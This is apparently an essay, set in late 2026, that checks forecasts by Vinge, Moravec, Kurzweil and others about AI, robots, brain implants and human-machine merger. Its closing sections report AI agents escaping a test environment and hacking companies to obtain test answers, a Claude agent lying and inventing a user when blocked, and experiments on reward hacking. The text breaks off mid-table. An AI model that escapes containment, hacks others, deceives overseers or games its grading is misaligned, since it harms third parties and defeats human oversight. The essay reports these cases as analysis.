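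Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts in response to the estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The most bullish of the group had previously given this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. As of December 2026, Vinge's longer forecast is still open and on course, and if the group is right, it will come true before its deadline.

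### Reasoning came before housework

Moravec expected robots to acquire abilities in the order that animals did, with reasoning last. Instead, machines were proving famous theorems while most household robots could only clean floors or mow lawns.

This is odd, because Moravec had explained better than almost anyone why seeing and moving are harder for machines than calculation. He knew that programs could already reason about narrow subjects, but he thought their symbols meant nothing until a person interpreted them. A medical program, for example, needed a doctor to enter the symptoms and carry out the treatment. He proposed giving the robot a working model of the physical world first, and then adding reasoning to it. In *Rise of the Robots*, a third-generation robot can explain that it put candles on the table because its owner likes candlelit dinners. Moravec did not foresee that a machine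 could learn to give that explanation from an enormous amount of human writing, as chatbots can in 2026, without ever having handled a candle.

Moravec's dates for robots have fared badly. He expected that by 2010 person-sized robots would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish, but no such general-purpose robot was in ordinary use by then. He did better on smaller machines. He described a vacuum cleaner low enough to fit under furniture, which would learn its way around a home and return to a dock to recharge and empty itself. Companies later sold such machines, although only his latest one satisfied him.

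Driverless cars show how long it took to make machines reliable. In October 1995 an experimental vehicle from Carnegie Mellon crossed the United States, driving itself more than 95 percent of the way with a 25-MIPS laptop. Waymo first offered the public rides with nobody at the wheel 25 years later, in Phoenix. Moravec understood the problem of reliability. He wrote that customers rejected factory robots that worked perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs, and that a robot had to run for six months before they would forgive a mistake. But he underestimated how long robots would take to become reliable in places that nobody had prepared for them. Robots spread sooner in warehouses, where the owner controls the floor, and Amazon announced its millionth robot in 2025.

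Moravec expected more computing power to lead to human-level ability, but he wrote that he would be proved wrong if people someday found skills that robots could not master even with enough power to match the whole brain. He estimated that matching a monkey's brain would take 5 million MIPS. The $999 graphics card has about ten times that power, yet no household robot on sale is as agile as a monkey or learns as quickly from experience. This is evidence against the idea that machines gain abilities soon after the hardware is available. It is weaker evidence that brains have some ability computers lack, because roboticists have little data to train their machines on. The internet contains vast amounts of text but few records of touch and grip.

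His forecast that robots would outperform people at every job by 2040 is still open. It requires both physical and mental ability, and machines are behind his schedule on the physical side and ahead of it on the mental side. He also expected the first universal robots to help robotics overtake information technology as a business, which has not happened. His prediction that machines would have discovered most of what science knows in 2050 has fared better. After the proofs of 2026, it looks easier to believe than a robot that can dust, although it originally seemed more extravagant.

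### Faster computers or better methods

In the 1970s Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that researchers needed only theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought the computers were far too slow. He later found that the power available to individual AI programs had stayed at about one MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones as prices fell. Power then rose to 1,000 MIPS by 2000, and robots began to do things that had been impossible.

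That history supports Moravec, but the record since then gives McCarthy more credit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in ability. Kaplan also wrote that the company trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, less than outsiders had supposed.

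By Moravec's estimate of $10^{14}$ operations a second, a brain would perform about $10^{23}$ operations in thirty years, so training one of these models could still take up to a thousand times as much computing as a person does by the age of thirty. By Kurzweil's higher estimate, it would take about five times as much. If Moravec's estimate is closer, a computer as fast as a brain was never going to be enough to reach human ability, because machines learn much less efficiently than people do.

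Software and hardware are also hard to separate, because researchers need computers to find out which algorithms work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress depends on both:

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research computing})^{0.45}$$

Doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and computing makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have bought more computing to keep its newly productive researchers busy, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80 percent to less than half. The exponents are assumptions, but the argument does not depend on their exact values. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

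Lanier expected poor software to hold machines back. Kurzweil replied that neural networks and similar systems would get round the problem, and he has turned out to be right.

### The bet on the Turing test

Neither Kapor nor Kurzweil has won yet, but machines have already passed easier versions of the test. In Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a particular character, and 36 percent of the time when it was not.

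A result far above 50 percent shows that these judges were poor at telling people from machines, since they would have done better by tossing a coin. Passing also depended heavily on acting, because GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge in both conditions but passed only when it was playing a character.

The rules of the bet make the test much harder for the computer. Each judge has two hours with every candidate, 24 times as long, and can come back to anything that sounded odd. The judges would probably also be experienced and know the habits of chatbots. A machine that can prove the local smoothing conjecture would have to pretend that it can't, and keep its invented life story consistent through six hours of questions. The models of late 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4.5, so Kurzweil now looks more likely to win. Kapor's best hope is that companies have little commercial reason to build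 a machine that hides what it is for two hours.

### The other arrival dates

The table shows the status of the main forecasts that set a date for machine ability or speed. "On course" means that the forecast would come true on time if recent progress continued.

| Forecast | Deadline | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Missed |
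| Warwick: robots may reach human intelligence | About 2007 | Missed |
| Moravec: robots that do simple chores of many kinds | 2010 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: a $4,000 computer as fast as a brain | 2019 | Missed |
| Moravec: robots that learn their jobs by practice | 2020 | Missed, outside laboratories and some special uses |
| Vinge, in his abstract: the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Missed |
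| Warwick: computer brains roughly match human ones | 2019 to 2029 | Open, on course for many kinds of mental work |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open, on course |
| Moravec: a $1,000 computer as fast as a brain | About 2030 | Almost reached |
| Vinge, in his essay: greater-than-human intelligence | 2030 | Open, on course |
| Moravec: robots that rehearse actions in their heads | 2030 | Open, behind |
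| Moravec: robots better than people at every job | 2040 | Open, ahead in reasoning and behind in physical work |

Every prediction in the table with a deadline before 2025 missed it, and a reader in 2020 would have had good reason to dismiss the whole group. Several of the later deadlines now look reasonable. The forecasters were too optimistic about the early stages, especially for robots, and did not foresee how suddenly machine reasoning would improve. Vinge has the best record among those who gave dates for superhuman machines, but only if he is judged by the prediction in his essay rather than the one in its abstract.

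### Why Kurzweil scores 86 percent and 7 percent

Kurzweil attached dates to so many predictions that people have tried to score them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he told a critic early in 2010 that 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 (94 percent) were entirely or essentially correct. By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) had divided the same book's claims about the same year into 147 predictions and counted 127 of them (86 percent) as correct.

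Other people rated Kurzweil's predictions much lower. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013), nine volunteers judged 172 statements about 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. Another group, recruited through a website called Youtopia, judged them separately. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 assessors and 105 statements about 2019. The blogger Dan Luu checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found that four of the 59 he could rate were right.

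| Who marked | What they marked | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 statements about 2009 | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| The Youtopia volunteers | The same 172 | 30% true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 105 statements about 2019 | About 24% true or weakly true |
| Luu | 59 statements, for dates from 1985 to 2019 | 7% true |

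Luu's figure and Kurzweil's cover different sets of forecasts. Kurzweil marked only his ten-year forecasts, while Luu's list included many of Kurzweil's twenty-year forecasts, which nearly everyone agrees were worse. Armstrong's assessors chose "false", the lowest of the five marks, in more than half of their verdicts on the forecasts for 2019.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the marking rules. Kurzweil treated a prediction as "essentially correct" if it was only a few years late, because his book had made its predictions by decade. He also read ordinary words generously. He had written that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and counted this as true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore music players on their sleeves. He also counted his prediction that displays would project images onto the eye as true, based on a few military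 and specialist displays. IEEE Spectrum observed that some of his predictions, read this loosely, had already come true when he made them.

Luu, at the other extreme, required every part of a statement to be true. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2019 "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use. Neural networks did come into wide use and became the most important technology in the field. Genetic algorithms, which breed solutions by imitating natural selection, never became nearly as important, so Luu marked the whole statement false. An examiner who scored the two parts separately would have marked one right and one wrong.

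Splitting a prediction into parts can also inflate a forecaster's score. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil scored 50 percent on the sentence even though its only interesting claim was wrong.

The same verdicts can produce different scores depending on how they are combined. In 2020, Armstrong counted every mark from every assessor and found that about 12 percent were "true". Luu instead averaged the marks for each of Kurzweil's 105 statements and rounded to the nearest grade, which left only three as "true". He presented this as the sounder figure. But averaging also reduced the number graded "false" to 32, or about 30 percent, because a few dissenters are enough to pull a statement's average towards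 the middle.

None of these scores accounts for how hard a prediction was. Luu noticed that the ones Kurzweil got right tended to be dull, such as continued economic growth and wider use of cochlear implants. His predictions about virtual reality particularly hurt his score in the 2019 exercise. Two of his predictions for 2019, that most meetings and most teaching would be remote, came true a year late, when the pandemic closed offices and schools. Armstrong had asked his assessors to judge the world as it was in 2019, so the pandemic did not improve Kurzweil's score. Kurzweil was right that the technology would be good enough, but people chose not to use it that way until they had to.

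## Has machine intelligence become part of human minds?

The merger forecasts have fared differently depending on the kind of merger predicted. By late 2026, perhaps 200 people had received an implant that lets them control a computer or other device with their brain signals, all for medical reasons. Far more people used chatbots every day without surgery, and nobody had copied a human mind into a computer.

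### Who has an implant

By September 2024, fewer than 70 people worldwide had used such an implant, all in clinical trials, according to *On the Horizon* (2026), a study by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. The number has since roughly tripled, mostly because of China.

| Group | People with implants | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| All Chinese teams | About 120, with the device in place for over a month | November 2026 |
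| Neuralink | More than 30 | November 2026 |
| Synchron | 10 | November 2025 |
| Paradromics | At least 1 | September 2026 |

These come to a little over 160. University trials add several dozen more, for a total of about 200. That figure is rough because the dates differ and some early volunteers no longer have their devices.

The Chinese figure comes from a trade-site article, 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), which warns against treating the 120 implants as 120 paying customers. China approved the first implant for commercial use in March 2026, and doctors had written 12 prescriptions for it by November. The device, Neuracle's NEO, has eight contacts that rest on the brain's outer covering (Kovalev, *Brain-computer interfaces in China*, 2026). It detects when a person with a neck injury wants to close or open a hand, and an air-powered glove does the gripping.

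US regulators have allowed Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016, to begin the large trial that normally comes before an application for approval. This permission is not approval of the device itself, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

GAO also reports that more than 200,000 people have implants that send electrical pulses into the brain, for example to reduce the tremors of Parkinson's disease. Many patients, then, will accept brain surgery if the benefit is large enough. But these implants are poor evidence of merger, because they treat disease and don't give the patient access to a computer's abilities.

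### How much gets through

The most thorough record of life with an implant is *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026), which describes one 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he intends. A language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

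Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. He produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. Wires still ran through his skin to a cart of computers, and his carers needed about 20 minutes each day to set up the system.

The study's best accuracy and best speed came from different conditions. When the participant read sentences from a screen and tried to voice them, accuracy exceeded 99 percent, but he managed only about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, he reached about 50 words a minute with 96.5 percent accuracy. In everyday use, he rated 53 percent of his sentences as completely correct at the first attempt.

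Vinge thought in 1993 that 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients. How 56 words a minute compares with that rate depends on how one counts the bits. At six characters a word, including the space, it is 5.6 characters a second.

| Way of counting | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Eight bits for each character, as computers store plain text | 45 |
| A free choice among 125,000 words | 16 |
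| About one bit for each character, because English is so predictable | 6 |

Even the most generous count is less than half of Vinge's figure. The same man achieved 2.9 bits per second when moving a cursor with his brain signals. But Vinge was right about the benefit, and patients needed less capacity than he had supposed.

Other teams have improved on parts of this. A patient in Shanghai has a second implant to read the tones that distinguish Mandarin words, according to Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026). She reached about 110 characters a minute in silent speech, with more than 90 percent accuracy. Paradromics (2026) reported that its first participant had used a device that lies entirely under the skin to talk to her grandchildren by phone, in her own words.

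Researchers at the University of California, Davis, turned brain signals directly into a voice, without converting them to text first, with a delay of about 10 milliseconds. A trained singer who had lost her voice to ALS sang a musical scale with the system. According to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026), reanalysis raised the share of intelligible words to 94 percent, and outside experts wanted to see that result repeated in real time.

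Vinge's other figure, 1 megabit per second, was for signals entering the brain through the optic nerve. The closest device is a chip under the retina with 378 light-sensitive pixels, which Holz and colleagues (2025) tested in people who had lost their central vision with age. After a year, 26 of the 32 patients they could assess saw meaningfully better. If each pixel were set to on or off 30 times a second, the chip would deliver about 11,000 bits per second, or roughly one percent of Vinge's figure. Nobody has built the web of electrodes needed to reach Vinge's rate.

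### Has an implant made anyone more intelligent?

No study has shown that an implant raised a healthy person's intelligence. GAO suggests that an implant for hands-free typing could let a person without paralysis work faster, but the speeds achieved so far make this unlikely. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of earlier trials, gives speeds of 36 words a minute for typing on a smartphone and 160 for natural conversation. The best previous result it lists for an implant was 78 words a minute, with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words, and a healthy person can dictate to a phone about twice as fast.

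Memory implants come closer to what Kurzweil had in mind. Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) studied epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The researchers recorded the firing patterns in the patients' brains when they memorised something successfully, then used similar patterns to stimulate the same region. The patients' scores on memory tests rose by about 35 percent. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have repaired a weakness, and the result gives little reason to expect the same improvement in a healthy person.

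Journalists sometimes overstate what current devices do. Vance, in *The Merge*, calls Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, "the closest thing we have to a cyborg" and writes of AI fused into his brain. Arbaugh is literally a cyborg, but his implant reads the movements he intends and passes them to a computer. He can use it to move a chess piece, but it doesn't help him choose the move.

Kurzweil's modest medical forecasts for 2019 did well. By then, several hundred thousand people had cochlear implants, though retinal implants had helped only a few hundred. His forecasts for 2029, of perfected brain connections and implants for memory and reasoning, look unlikely to come true. Three years before the deadline, the best brain connection for speech carries at most a few dozen bits per second.

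Regulators would also need much better evidence of safety before they let surgeons operate on healthy people. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, found that the trials were small, sometimes counted the same patients as other trials, and followed them too briefly. Tu concluded that doctors should not treat any type of implant as generally safe. Many implants also fail after the first year as signals weaken or batteries and other parts wear out, according to *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a staff paper from NSCEB, a US biotechnology commission. A paralysed person may reasonably accept these risks to speak again, but a healthy person would gain much less, such as faster typing.

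### Copying a brain

An uploader would need to know how a brain is wired, and biologists have made progress with small brains. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal Wiring Diagram of an Adult Brain*, mapped a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Another team released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in 2025, with about 166,000 neurons. To make these maps, researchers cut a dead brain into very thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

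A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the female fly's. Correcting the fly map took roughly 33 person-years, so correcting a human map at the same rate would take about 20 million person-years, though better software could reduce this enormously. The images would also be hard to store. Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain in 2024, and the images filled 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger, so its images would fill about 1.7 billion terabytes.

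Even a perfect map of a brain's wiring would not be a working copy. It would show which neurons connect, but much less about how strongly one affects another, how chemicals such as dopamine change their behaviour, or how learning alters the connections. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a worm with only 302 neurons, and decades later they still couldn't predict its behaviour from the map alone.

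The fly has given more encouraging results. Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated its brain from its wiring, using the same simple equation for every neuron. When they stimulated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the model's predictions. Wiring alone can therefore explain some reflexes. To survive as an upload, a person would also need to keep their memories and personality, which depend on details the model left out.

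Moravec's imaginary surgeon avoided this problem by measuring the signals in a living brain, which would supply much of the information that a map of dead tissue lacks. No existing instrument can do that for every neuron in even a small piece of human brain. Moravec gave no date for uploading and Kurzweil's forecast is for 2099, so neither prediction has failed. Progress with flies has made the early steps more believable, but uploading a human brain is still not close.

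### From chess teams to chess programs

Vinge suggested in 1993 that chess tournaments should admit teams of a person and a computer. Five years later, in León, Spain, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match of "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer during the game. They drew 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov recalled that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. He thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are too few to prove this, but the result is consistent with the idea that a good tool helps the weaker player more.

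Vinge's proposal had its best result in a 2005 tournament on the website Playchess, which let people enter in any combination with computers. Several grandmasters took part with strong machines, but two American amateurs won using three ordinary computers. They were skilled at steering the programs, looking deeply into promising positions and comparing different programs' recommendations. Their win showed how much people could achieve by guiding software, as Vinge had hoped.

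The programs then improved until their human partners had little left to contribute. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use computers, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. People may still contribute a little in ways that a draw doesn't show, but they almost never change the result.

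Partnership between humans and machines in chess was therefore useful for roughly 10 to 20 years. Licklider had guessed in 1960 that human-computer symbiosis in general might be useful for 15 years before machines pulled ahead. Chess suits machines unusually well because the rules never change and a program can play millions of practice games, so partnership may stay useful for much longer in other kinds of work.

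### Do people with AI outperform AI alone?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. If scores follow a bell curve, an average team would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's solo performances.

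The same experiments show why people may feel that AI helps them. Human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 74th percentile. A user who compares the result with their own earlier work will notice that improvement, but usually won't see what the AI would have done alone.

When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than the people alone. When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse, probably because they overruled good advice as well as bad. Teams of people and AI also did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most tested systems much weaker than those of 2026.

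In later trials, the chatbot GPT-4 helped doctors more with managing patients' care than with diagnosis. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 doctors to work through difficult diagnoses, some with GPT-4 and some without it. The median score was 76 percent with the chatbot and 74 percent without, while the chatbot alone scored 92 percent. In a trial published in 2025, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

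Chatbots identified medical conditions far more often on their own than when members of the public used them. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Chatbots given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Users left out important details and sometimes failed to pick the right suggestion from the chatbot's answer.

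This is a failure of communication, so a better interface might correct much of it. A chatbot that asked about the missing symptoms, as a doctor would, could remove one cause. The results therefore support Vinge's view that interfaces deserve as much attention as machine intelligence. They give less support to his hope, in a talk on the Singularity (Vinge (2005)), that intelligence amplification would let researchers "keep up" as the runaway approached. To keep up, people would have to keep contributing as the machines improve, and in the studies above they often made the result worse.

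People still add a great deal to longer and messier work. OpenAI's agents failed at many of the company's research tasks in late 2026, so a researcher who can correct some of those failures is valuable. Evidence from chess and medicine suggests that people's contribution will shrink wherever the agents become more reliable than the people checking them. People may also want to stay involved for reasons that test scores don't measure, such as keeping the right to decide.

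### Is a chatbot part of its user's mind?

A machine that makes a person's results worse could still be part of that person's mind, since human memory also makes mistakes. Clark and Chalmers's conditions for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind concern how he uses it, so they can also be applied to a chatbot. The answer is different for a chatbot asked about something new than for a personal agent that stores its user's own notes, plans and messages.

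| Condition | Chatbot answering a new question | Agent holding the user's own records |
|---|---|---|
| The user rarely acts without it when it is relevant | True of some heavy users | Likely, if it runs their calendar and messages |
| The information is easy to reach | Yes, with a phone and a connection | Yes, with a phone and a connection |
| The user accepts it automatically | Some do, but chatbots still make things up | More reasonable, if the agent reports the records accurately |
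| The user consciously accepted it in the past | No | Yes, for what the user wrote or approved |

A chatbot's answer to a new question is therefore more like advice from another person than a belief its user already held. An agent with a good record of its user's life is the strongest candidate yet for machine intelligence that is part of a human mind. Unlike Otto's notebook, it can update related records when its user tells it that one fact has changed.

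The agent can act when nobody is consulting it, which counts against treating it as part of the user's mind. If it buys a train ticket while the user is asleep, it seems closer to a secretary than to a memory. That resemblance does not rule it out, because Clark and Chalmers allowed that another person could sometimes hold part of someone's beliefs. But the more an agent decides by itself, the less natural it is to call its decisions the user's own thinking.

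Clark (2025), in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, still defends the idea that people have always thought with the help of outside tools, and argues that they must now learn which ones to trust, and when. This advice is sensible, but it is in tension with the condition of automatic acceptance, since a careful user will check important answers. The man with ALS faces the same tension, because he reviews each sentence his decoder produces before treating it as what he meant.

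### What the forecasters say now

Kurzweil still expects human-level machine intelligence in 2029, but he has moved his date for humans to join with it from 2029 to the 2030s. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that tiny robots in the bloodstream will connect the brain's outer layers to computers on the internet during that decade, and that the combination will have multiplied human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. No one has tested anything like these robots in a human brain, so a safe connection in the 2030s looks very ambitious.

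Musk founded Neuralink partly because he feared, as Moravec and Warwick had, that people would be left behind. On Lex Fridman's podcast in August 2024, he compared a fast machine's experience of human conversation to talking to a tree. He suggested that an implant might carry a megabit per second, Vinge's figure for the optic nerve, by 2029. Counting raw data could make this target appear to be met, because equipment of the kind used in the speech trial typically samples each electrode 30,000 times a second, so 256 electrodes produce far more than a megabit per second. The fair test is how much the user can say or receive, and by that measure implants fall short of the forecast by a factor of more than ten thousand.

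Neuralink's own growth plan provides a firmer check. *Neuralink statistics*, a page on the fan site ElonX, compares the plan shown to investors, as reported in 2023, with the site's count of actual implants. Neuralink planned 38 users by the end of 2025 and had 19. It planned 117 by the end of 2026, and in late November it reported "30+". The plan calls for 616 by the end of 2027. Musk also announced high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery for 2026, according to *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials*, a post on the blog of the retailer Basenor. The number of patients does not yet reflect either change.

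Paradromics says its technology is meant to "restore and enhance human capabilities", but gives no date for the enhancement. GAO describes a scenario for the next ten years in which healthy people use implants for purposes such as controlling drones or communicating directly between brains. It says laws and public attitudes could limit such implants even if they work.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has since co-founded the brain-interface company Merge Labs, wrote in a 2017 essay that most Silicon Valley guesses for the date of human-machine merger fell between 2025 and 2075. He thought the merger had already begun, because phones directed what people did and search engines determined what they thought. This broad sense of merging is close to Poster's loose use of "cyborg" in 1994, and it makes the forecast almost impossible to get wrong. Being influenced by a phone is a much smaller change than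 the one Moravec wanted, in which people would understand what the machines had discovered.

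## Has the danger appeared?

Warwick and Musk wanted people to merge with machines partly as a defence against them, but brain implants do not yet provide one. By December 2026 no machine had taken power from people, and the extinctions, engineered plagues and wars that the 1990s warnings described had not happened. But some steps in the arguments had come true. Developers who wanted to slow down had found it hard to do so together, and AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' computers.

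### Calls to slow down

Vinge thought competition would keep development going even if every government feared the result. Events in 2026 tested a milder version of this claim, because the leading companies said publicly that they might need to slow down.

In June Anthropic became the first of the leading AI companies to call for a worldwide way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In late July more than 1,200 employees of these companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not say that AI should be slowed down yet. Most of their colleagues did not sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces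 a rough count from the day the statement appeared, when 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's had signed.

The signatories said that no company could risk easing off alone, which Axios called a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so it will break any agreement that nobody enforces. The companies' position may be less hopeless. Altman said that pacing development was "in everyone's interest". If each company would really prefer to go slowly as long as its rivals did too, it needs only good evidence that they are doing so, which inspectors might be able to provide.

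On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with him that day. President Trump disagreed, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that rivals who agree to move more slowly than competition would force them to are giving subscribers less for their money. Amodei had expected legal trouble and had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions. Altman thought the companies could start without one. The plaintiffs' lead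 lawyer said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies governed its safety, and the plaintiffs did not object to the companies asking for regulation.

Vinge attributed competition to human nature. As the suit illustrates, American companies also have a legal duty to compete, which Congress could relax.

A single company proved able to restrain itself, at least for a while. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into other companies in July. It paused again in September, when agents escaped despite its security improvements (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). Between the two pauses, it released GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model. At about the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a post that no company had solved alignment (the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals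 its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

A month after Amodei's essay, METR estimated that his company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. So far, Vinge has been right that fear alone does not slow the race. His stronger claim, that the race would continue even if every government were terrified, is untested because the US government was not.

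### Laws so far

American states have gone further than the federal government. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article on the trade site The Paypers, describes the main state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report such incidents within 72 hours. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

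These laws should help outsiders learn what the companies are doing. They do not limit how capable a model may become, so they hardly test Vinge's prediction that a ban would just let somebody else develop the technology first.

Trump signed an order in June that set up voluntary evaluations of new models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

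*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals before Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The time horizons METR measures were doubling every 3.6 months in late 2026. If that continued, models could complete tasks 32 times as long by the time the measures began.

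### Agents that escape

Vinge argued that nobody could confine a superhuman mind, because it would think fast enough to talk its keepers into freeing it. In July 2026, much less capable OpenAI agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

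This supports Vinge's conclusion more than it supports his reasoning. The agents had no overwhelming advantage over people in general, so the failure had more to do with the quality of the containment, which engineers can improve. The second escape, in September, suggests that improving it is harder than it sounds.

The agents broke into the company to get the answers to a hacking test that people had set them, not to gain power. No writer of the 1990s seems to have worried about machines doing this. But the episode shows that a program can do harm in pursuit of a score, whether or not it has motives in Searle's sense.

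The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents involving all the major AI companies, and wanted companies to log them and open the worst to deeper investigation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a November lecture in which Paul Christiano described another case. A Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute was evaluating posted malicious code online to complete its task. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent lied and invented a user to take its side.

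Such oversight may get harder. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in December that people are finding it harder to monitor the most capable models.

### Cheating that spreads

Incidents show that something can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often or why it happens, which experiments can measure better. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments used about 20,000 agents based on six leading models.

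Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. In some experiments, the agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
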